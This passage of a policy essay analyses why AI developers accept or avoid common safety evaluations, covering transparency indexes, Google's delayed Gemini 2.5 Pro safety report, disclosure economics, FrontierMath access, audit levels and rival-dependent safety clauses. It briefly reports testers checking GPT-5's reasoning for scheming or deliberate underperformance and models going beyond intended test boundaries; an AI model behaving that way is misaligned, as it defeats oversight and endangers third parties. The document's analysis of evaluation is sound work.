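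Among the six companies scored every year, Meta also fell from first to last on the transparency index while its FLI grade was rising. A company that wants to look responsible therefore has some choice about which index to mention.

xAI went the other way. It fell from a D to an F, and in 2026 it didn't return FLI's survey for the first time since the index began. A company that expects a poor grade whatever it does may stop trying.

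Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to reach the top. If they are right, developers seeking legitimacy will do only about as much as their peers, which would be discouraging for common evaluations.

### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

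Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to all its free users. The company said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card with the production version.

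Six days later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul. Google told them it had tested the model before release, but didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institute had tested it too.

Google published the model card 22 days after the release, on April 16, with only a short section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with detailed results, concluding that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in the document but did not name them.

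Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and disclose who its outside testers were and when they ran their tests.

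Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had received the model only after its public release.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause. The commitments set no deadline for public reports, and they require companies to assess risks before release, which Google says it did. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* therefore accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that clause. The charge about outside testers is much stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments took part and for five months did not, even when reporters asked.

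Google was more forthcoming afterwards. When it launched Gemini 3 that November, it announced that it had given the UK institute early access and named the same three private testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google has since extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Google also answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with the US centre in May 2026.

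The letter may have contributed to this, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models had also begun to apply that August. Google's FLI grade didn't change, and FLI's reviewers still found it unclear who at Google could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

### When media scrutiny works

Journalists have changed developers' behaviour in other cases. After Vox exposed contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues cite this example in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), where they ask whether the media could make developers behave safely without any regulator.

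In the model, each developer makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Each user can always adopt, never adopt, or follow the advice of a news outlet. A careful outlet investigates and passes the cost on to its users, while a careless one is free and right half the time. Over time, developers and users copy the strategies that earn the most.

In one of the paper's settings, adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer, and safety reduces its payoff by 0.1. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time. If every user follows that outlet, a safe developer wins 90% of them, for a net payoff of 0.26. An unsafe developer wins only the 10% whom the outlet misinforms, for a payoff of 0.04.

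Everyone else treats safe and unsafe developers alike, so the incentive comes entirely from people who follow the careful outlet. Safety therefore pays if

*share of users following the careful outlet × (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of adoption > cost of safety*

With these numbers, a little over 31% of users have to follow the outlet for safety to be worthwhile. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, safety would not be worthwhile even if every user followed it.

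Scrutiny can also undermine itself by making developers safe enough that users stop paying for it. In this setting, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for careful news. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting every product and not paying for careful news. Unsafe developers then return, and careful news becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles in their simulations. Of the more than a million starting points they tried, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. The population could escape that outcome when individuals occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

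The model is about users, but its reasoning also applies to policy if "adoption" means that a legislator takes a developer's advice. One important difference is that a user who trusts the wrong developer bears the loss, while a legislator who does so mostly harms other people and so has less reason to pay for good information. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) treats commentators as self-interested too, and concludes that good scrutiny depends on what it costs them and what they gain from it.

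A common evaluation would make safety comparisons more accurate and easier to do. In April 2025, reporters could see that Google's safety report was missing, but they had no easy way to find out whether Gemini was more dangerous than its rivals. They could have looked this up if there had been published scores from a single protocol.

### Does trust bring influence?

Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 transparency index informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in Congress. But that influence belongs to the people who compile such indexes, and the companies with the best scores don't obviously have more influence than their competitors.

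xAI got an F from FLI in July 2026, and less than three months later it was among the developers whose chiefs signed the White House accord with the president, alongside the top-graded Anthropic. IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, was not among the signatories. The government mostly wanted the companies with the most powerful models, and IBM doesn't make them.

AI developers can be invited into policy debates without being believed. Anthropic has probably done the most to appear credible on safety, and its record with California's governor is mixed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the company's qualified support, then signed SB 53, which it had endorsed. Anthropic's position may not have influenced either decision. Its standing with its own staff isn't secure either, since some of the researchers who quit in February 2026 worked there.

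### Pledges as a cheaper way to earn credit

A developer that wants to be believed may not need a test. A pledge gets a company favourable headlines on the day it signs, at little expense and with no risk of a bad score. Wang and colleagues warn that public commitments can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

The usual reply is that critics can use broken pledges against the company that made them. In 2025, Google's critics could quote the exact text of its 2023 and 2024 promises, and a company that had promised nothing would have been harder to accuse.

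Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to a developer, and either a pledge or a common test would earn it. The pledge would reduce that benefit by 1 and the test would reduce it by 6, including the risk of a bad result. The developer should choose the pledge unless its expected loss from breaking it is more than 5. If it would lose 20 in a scandal over a broken pledge, the test is the better choice only when the chance of a scandal is above 25%.

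For most companies it has probably been lower than that. Many Seoul signatories missed part of their promise, and few faced anything like the letter to Google. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its release. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

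The damage also spreads to companies that did nothing wrong. Miller used the Gemini case to call for "real regulation", and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Nolan and Kahn in April that lawmakers would have to impose transparency rules if the lapses continued. Such rules would bind every developer, including those that had published their reports on time. A company that dislikes regulation therefore suffers only part of the harm from its own broken promise, and one that wants regulation may not mind the result.

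Vague wording protects companies further. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months. That would make a broken promise easier to prove, but it would also make companies more reluctant to sign. Those still willing to sign would have less to lose by taking a test.

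## Trade secrets and the fear of comparison

Another advantage of a pledge over a test is that a company can make one without revealing anything about its models to rivals. A developer that lets outsiders test a model may reveal something a competitor can use. It may also end up at the bottom of a ranking. These two fears are easy to confuse, because a company that expects a bad score can say it is protecting its trade secrets, and outsiders usually can't check. But they need different remedies, because better security can stop a leak but can't change the fact that some company will come last in any ranking.

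### What testers can learn

How much a developer could lose by revealing information in a test depends on what the tester gets to see. This table lists the main kinds of information in rough order of their value to a rival.

| What access reveals | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Training details, such as data sources and filtering methods | Copy them in its own next model | Possibly years |
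| The model's written reasoning | Train its own model to reason in the same way | Until its own model catches up |
| Unreleased abilities | Learn what is possible and set its researchers to work on it | Months |
| Known weaknesses | Point them out to customers, or check its own model for them | Until the developer fixes them |
| Release dates | Bring forward its own launch | Weeks |
| Answers from a public product | Little that it couldn't do by buying access | Until the next model |

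Training details come first because a rival could use them in every model it builds afterwards. The order of the middle rows is debatable. A known weakness, for example, is more useful to a criminal than to another developer. Release dates lose their value on launch day, but the Raine family's claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out ahead of Google suggests that companies may care a lot about them.

A common evaluation of models already on sale requires only the information in the last row of the table. Pre-release access also reveals unreleased abilities and release dates, and an audit may extend to training details. Developers have reason to worry about sharing the information at the top of the table. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, although they give these as examples of weak internal security, not of careless testers.

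### Distillation

Answers from a public product do have some value in bulk. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability without most of the research behind it. Distillation can work better if the answers come with the stronger model's written reasoning, or with the probability it gave each possible next word, because these show more of how it reached an answer.

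AILuminate's 12,000 prompts add very little to this danger. Its organisers publish only grades, and a rival willing to break the terms of use could collect far more answers through an ordinary account. A model's raw reasoning is more sensitive. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI let several outside testers read GPT-5's reasoning to look for signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance. A developer could reasonably allow that and still object to a tester publishing thousands of pages of the reasoning.

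### What trade-secret law requires

US federal law protects information as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it isn't generally known and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The owner loses this protection once the information becomes public.

Trade secret law gives a developer's lawyers good reason to be careful with testers. If the company gave testers its training notes without a confidentiality agreement, a rival that later got hold of the notes could argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. A signed agreement mostly solves this problem, so the law explains why testers have to sign one but not why a developer would turn them away.

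Much of what a common evaluation publishes probably isn't a trade secret, because a competitor can't rebuild a chatbot from a grade such as "Good". Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the details directly.

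AI companies rely on trade-secret suits partly because they have relatively little other legal protection for their technology, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. But these suits can fail. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A company that can't count on a court to repair the damage from a leak has more reason to be strict about what it shares.

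### How exposure cost keeps developers silent

If publishing a score costs nothing and customers assume the worst about unpublished scores, every developer except the lowest-scoring one should publish. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that this reasoning fails when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. Investors who hear nothing from a company then can't tell whether it has bad news or wants to avoid that cost.

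A simplified version of the model shows how much difference the cost makes. Suppose that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, and that publishing a score costs a developer *c*. Somewhere there is a developer, with quality *x*, for whom publishing and silence are equally good. Everyone below *x* stays silent, so customers expect a silent developer to have the average quality of that group, which is half of *x*. The developer at *x* would keep *x* − *c* if it published. Therefore

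*x − c = x ÷ 2, which gives x = 2c*

| Exposure cost | Who stays silent | What customers assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer with a score of 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Everyone below 10 | 5 |
| 15 | Everyone below 30 | 15 |
| 30 | Everyone below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

If publishing costs 15, a developer at 25 would keep only 10 by publishing, but customers would pay it as if it were a 15 if it didn't publish. At a cost of 50, even a perfect developer gains nothing by publishing. Each additional point of exposure cost stops developers across two more points of the scale from publishing, so modest improvements in security could lead quite a few more to publish.

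The assumption that every developer loses the same amount from exposure is doubtful, because the best developer probably has the most worth copying. Suppose most developers lose 5 by publishing, but those scoring above 80 lose 60. The developers above 80 now stay silent, since even a score of 100 would leave them with only 40. Customers know that some silent developers are excellent, so they raise their estimate of every silent developer to about 43. A developer at 45 would be left with 40 if it published, so it stays silent too. The cut-off below which ordinary developers stay silent rises from 10 to about 48, so the leaders' secrecy, however well justified, helps other companies hide that their models are mediocre.

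### If the test leaked only the score

A hypothetical test can help show whether a developer's objection to an evaluation is about leaks. The tester asks a model hidden questions, forgets its answers, and publishes a single score. The model is already on sale, so the score can't reveal a planned launch or a new ability. If a developer would accept this test but refuses the actual evaluation, its objection is about leaks. If it would refuse this test too, it probably fears the ranking or has some complaint about the test. For example, it might think the questions are poor or worry that a plaintiff would quote the score in court.

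AILuminate came fairly close to these conditions, yet three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, have no grade because their providers objected. The providers may have feared a low grade or thought the test was poor, but fear of leaks can hardly explain their objections.

Chatbot Arena is a clearer case. Meta tested 27 private versions there before Llama 4 came out, and any visitor might have been reading their answers. A company worried mainly about exposing unreleased models would not have done that. The Arena's rules let Meta keep disappointing scores private, which was apparently enough to make the exposure acceptable.

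The fear of leaks explains a developer's reluctance much better when testers want an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. A thief who stole such a model could use it to attack people, so a developer might accept the imaginary test and still hesitate over the real one.

### Who approves the report

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester may use its findings for non-commercial research, but must first send OpenAI anything it wants to publish and get written approval. The terms of the contract and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. One excerpt lifts the restriction for results from the public version of a model but keeps it for results from any other version. A tester who found a problem in an early version could therefore still need permission to describe it after the launch. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality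 and factual accuracy, and that it has approved several for publication.

A right of approval would cause more trouble in a common evaluation than in a report on one company, where a slow review delays only that company's results. In a report on five companies, the developer in last place could hold up a table that the other four have already approved. The obvious fix is to decide before the test what the tester will publish, and to let developers remove only specific secrets, within a fixed number of days.

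In one well-documented case, the developer's edit to an outside review was small. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed how OpenAI had estimated whether criminals could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft of a research paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and said it did not change the review's conclusions.

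The deleted reference concerned OpenAI's response when METR asked what a model would have to do before OpenAI classified its capabilities as "High", the level at issue in the tests. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, set in advance, but did not share them. It's hard to see how a rival could benefit much from knowing such a threshold. Outsiders could use it to point out when a model had crossed it, so the wish to avoid being judged seems at least as likely a motive here as secrecy. The deletion itself may have simply followed a routine rule about drafts.

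Hattingh notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also explicitly exempt trade secrets from what developers must disclose. The exemption makes the laws easier to defend in court, but it lets developers make the first decision on what to leave out. Readers will often struggle to tell whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

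xAI has gone to court to argue that public disclosure would destroy its secrets. A California law known as AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets.

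xAI sued on December 29, 2025. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it told the court that the statute "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models. The day after suing, it posted a limited summary of its own and said that this revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted summaries.

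On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that wasn't enough for an injunction.

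An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force for now. xAI now argues that even an incomplete list of its sources could show competitors which data to gather. This is a better argument than the roadmap argument, since a rival might copy an unusual source. To be convincing, xAI would need to show, at least to the judge in private, that it has such a source. Supporters of the law, including the campaign group S.T.O.P. (2026), say xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. But xAI posted only a very limited summary, so its experience proves little about the effects of fuller disclosure.

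The free-speech claim could affect more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. Developers would then have less reason to fear mandatory disclosure, and so less reason to volunteer for tests. Two of the law's defenders told Transformer they expect xAI to lose.

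### When one contestant has seen the test

A test can also be compromised when a developer knows too much about it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.2% on it, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark.

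Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to Epoch's reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

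The later results give no sign that OpenAI broke its word. If it had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems it has than on the ones Epoch keeps back. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a mixed result for the next model:

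| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems Epoch holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% | 55% |

A company that has read the questions can train on similar ones without using the solutions, and this check can't detect that. OpenAI has all 290 questions in the easier tiers, and Epoch holds out only the solutions to 53 of them, so such training would raise both scores and leave no gap between them. Google has no way of knowing whether it happened. A rival could reasonably refuse to enter a ranking on these terms even if it had nothing to hide and nobody had cheated.

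Keeping problems private also lets fewer people spot mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch offers better terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. It charges for the programs that check solutions, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* promises access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". Any common evaluation should probably adopt that rule, whoever pays for it.

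### How other professions handle secrets

In response to the worry about leaks, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers, send unreleased products to testing laboratories, and pay penetration testers to break into their computer systems. These outsiders see very sensitive material under controlled terms. A financial auditor, for example, can read a company's contracts and accounts and then publish only an opinion on them.

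This is a convincing answer to the fear of leaks, but few organisations can test frontier models well, so the same people may see several competitors' secrets in one year and then go to work for one of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

The example of financial auditors and penetration testers does much less to answer the fear of ranking. Auditors don't publish a list of their clients from best to worst, and penetration testers normally report to the client alone. These professions show that a developer can let outsiders see its secrets, but not that it will let them compare it with its rivals.

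### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors need more access to reach more certain conclusions, so each of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels requires more access than the one below it. "Black-box" access means sending a model questions and reading its answers, "white-box" access means seeing everything inside it, and "gray-box" access is somewhere in between.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | When it might be ready (January 2026 estimate) |
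|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written reasoning; next-word probabilities; a few internal documents | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; some training data and logs; records of computing power; safety documents; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to every model; the training data; authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
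| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits, by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor can report only that it found no glaring problem in one system. At level 2, it repeats some of the company's own tests to check that the company ran them as described. At level 3, it follows major decisions as the company makes them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and the dates they give for reaching them depend on large investments starting soon.

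Each level of access exposes more of a developer's trade secrets, though level 1 already includes the written reasoning and next-word probabilities that someone would want for distilling a model. White-box access is far more dangerous, because anyone who copied the model's files would have the product itself.

A common evaluation requires less than level 1, because it needs only each model's answers to the same questions. One level 2 technique would still be useful: auditors develop a statistical signature of a model's behaviour to confirm that the version they tested is the one the company sells. Without a check like this, a developer could submit an unusually cautious version for grading and sell a different one.

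### Testing without handing over the secrets

Developers and testers have tried a few ways of limiting exposure. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI ran the expensive experiments itself and let outsiders examine the method. It gave METR a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of earlier tests. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed. The review led to better tests. For example, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of a biology benchmark because the earlier version had overstated their performance.

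But the arrangement gave OpenAI a lot of control. OpenAI ruled out any suggestion that would take it more than 14 business days to carry out, and METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole. The method is sensible when an experiment needs equipment that only a large developer owns, but it doesn't produce scores that anyone could compare with another company's.

OpenAI has also offered "zero data retention", under which it does not store what testers send to its models. This protects the tester's questions from the developer and would help avoid a repeat of the FrontierMath problem. Security also has to protect third parties, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside organisations.

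For the most sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too secret to share at all. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, so it would matter a good deal who set up the system.

The most ambitious idea is to run the model and the test together on sealed hardware, so that neither side can read the other's files and only the score comes out. This would come very close to the imaginary test that leaks nothing but the score. It would depend on hardware that can prove which software it is running. Brundage and colleagues place this kind of verification at level 4, and they want the leading developers to start trials of level 3 methods first. If secure access cut the exposure cost in the simplified Verrecchia model from 15 to 5, developers with scores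 between 10 and 30 would start to publish. Those below 10 would still refuse, but protecting trade secrets would be a less convincing excuse.

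## Why some developers join and others hold out

Better security can make a common evaluation less risky to join, but a developer may still prefer to let its rivals take the test. The earlier calculation about avoiding a law treated the industry as one actor, but developers decide separately. If the law never passes, they all avoid it, including any that did nothing to prevent it.

### A game with six developers

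Suppose six developers each decide whether to join a common evaluation. Joining costs 10. If at least four join, legislators drop a law that would have cost each developer 30. The table shows what one developer pays in total, depending on what the other five do.

| How many of the other five join | Cost if it joins | Cost if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 0 |

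A developer gains from joining only in the middle row, where it would be the fourth to join. There are therefore two stable outcomes. If nobody joins, no developer can do better by joining alone, and together the six pay 180. If exactly four join, none of them wants to leave, because the law would pass if one did, and the other two benefit without joining. Together, the six then pay only 40. But there are 15 possible groups of four, and every developer would prefer one that leaves it out.

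A developer that doesn't know what the others will do has to guess how likely it is to be the decisive fourth. Joining pays if

*chance of being decisive × 30 > 10*

so that chance has to be above one in three, which is a lot to ask. If each of the other five joins independently with the same probability, exactly three are most likely to join when that probability is 60%, and even then the chance is only 34.6%. If joining cost 11 instead of 10, no guess of this kind would justify it. An industry can therefore badly want to avoid a law while no single company thinks its own signature is worth the money.

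Customers or the government can change this by penalizing developers that stay out. With a penalty of 12, or any penalty above 10, joining is the better choice in every row of the table, and all six join. A penalty of 6 leaves the same two stable outcomes, but a developer now needs only a 13% chance of being decisive for joining to be the better choice.

The developers could also agree that a pledge takes effect only if all six sign. No developer then risks paying for a test that fails to stop the law, and every signature is decisive, so each developer does best to sign. But one company with some other reason to refuse can stop the pledge from taking effect.

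### The holdouts and their reasons

A holdout is a developer that stays outside an arrangement its main rivals have joined. The main holdouts have stayed out of the EU's code of practice, the White House accord or both.

| Developer | Stayed out of | Stated reason | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The EU code | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond the AI Act | Outside the code in January 2026; signed the accord that September |
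| xAI | Two of the code's three chapters | Harm to innovation, and overreach on copyright | Signed the accord |
| Microsoft and Amazon | The accord | None reported | Not among the companies that agreed to the December deadlines |
| Chinese developers | Both | None reported | Outside the code in January 2026 |

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the company's reasons for not signing the code. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, so Meta wasn't free-riding on the companies that did, and the six-developer game is a poor model of the code. Meta's signature on the accord suggests that it didn't object to outside auditors as such, at least when it could choose them and no regulator would see the report.

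xAI's stated reason fits its behaviour quite well. It refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, and five months later sued California over its training-data law. A company that simply wanted to avoid outside scrutiny would more naturally have refused the safety chapter, which calls for outside evaluators.

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to explain. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that developers were "moving together as one", which was not quite true. Stan's list of companies that agreed to the December deadlines still leaves both out. They could be free riders, benefiting from any goodwill the accord wins in Congress without hiring an auditor. But Microsoft signed the whole EU code and has a testing agreement with the US centre, so it isn't generally hostile to outside checks.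 The White House may also have cared less about companies better known for selling other developers' models through their cloud services.

In the game, Chinese developers have little to gain from preventing an American law, because it would burden them less than it would burden OpenAI. They also face practical obstacles. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release. They point out that Chinese law requires companies to store "important data" in the country and get government approval to send it abroad, while American rules restrict access in the other direction. A pledge that needed every major developer's signature would probably fail for these reasons alone. Testers can still include Chinese open-weight models in a comparison after release, since anyone can download them, and customers who insisted on a grade would put the same pressure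 on Alibaba as on Google.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written their worry about careless competitors into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a model needs before release. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

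The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was replacing a framework that no longer suited its models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the 2025 version, so the clause appears to be in force until OpenAI publishes the new text.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of this table is the situation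 those three do not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level can show strong safety | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
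| Anthropic has no clear lead and some competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive price or dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row may well turn out to be the most common.

Anthropic defends these clauses by arguing that if careful developers stop alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Acting alone does put a developer at a disadvantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing bill, so a rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more training on the same machines. An openly stated condition is also more honest than an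 absolute promise that the company would break under pressure. And it gives competitors a reason to be careful, because a rival that improves its safeguards can expect Anthropic to match them.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had taken back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and would excuse itself from delaying if it tried and failed to match a competitor's safety. In the current text, that excuse applies only to the third row. Thezvi's broader complaint is harder to answer: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If every company's strictness depends on the others', one careless developer can free all the others from their commitments.

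The clauses also depend on knowing how safe rivals' models are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Suppose two developers each try to match the other but underestimate its safeguards by 10%. Starting from a level of 100, one drops to 90, the other to 81, and the first to 73, though neither wanted to weaken anything. Comparable test results would slow or stop this decline. They would also make it harder for a company to use a rival's supposed carelessness as an excuse for weakening its own safeguards. A developer that has such a clause and means it therefore has a good reason to want a common evaluation.

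Recent events suggest that developers can sometimes hold back without a guarantee from rivals. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that competing developers would share. A summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal is not yet a protocol because OpenAI did not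 specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

### Competition law

Companies that want to coordinate on safety risk being accused of forming a cartel. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as an agreement to produce less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

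Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that developers made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and parallel behaviour alone doesn't suffice. Chief executives may make similar speeches because they have similar worries. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about future meetings between rivals.

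Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable if they concern different activities. A promise by several developers to delay their next models might well need a waiver, but testing one another's models apparently doesn't, since OpenAI and Anthropic did that in 2025 without one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would suit a common evaluation well, because its organisers mainly need to know which details to avoid sharing.

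Shared testing gives customers information for choosing between products, whereas an agreement to slow down gives them fewer or later products to choose from. Under shared testing, each developer still decides by itself when to release a model and what to charge. Published scores should increase competition, which is partly why developers dislike them.

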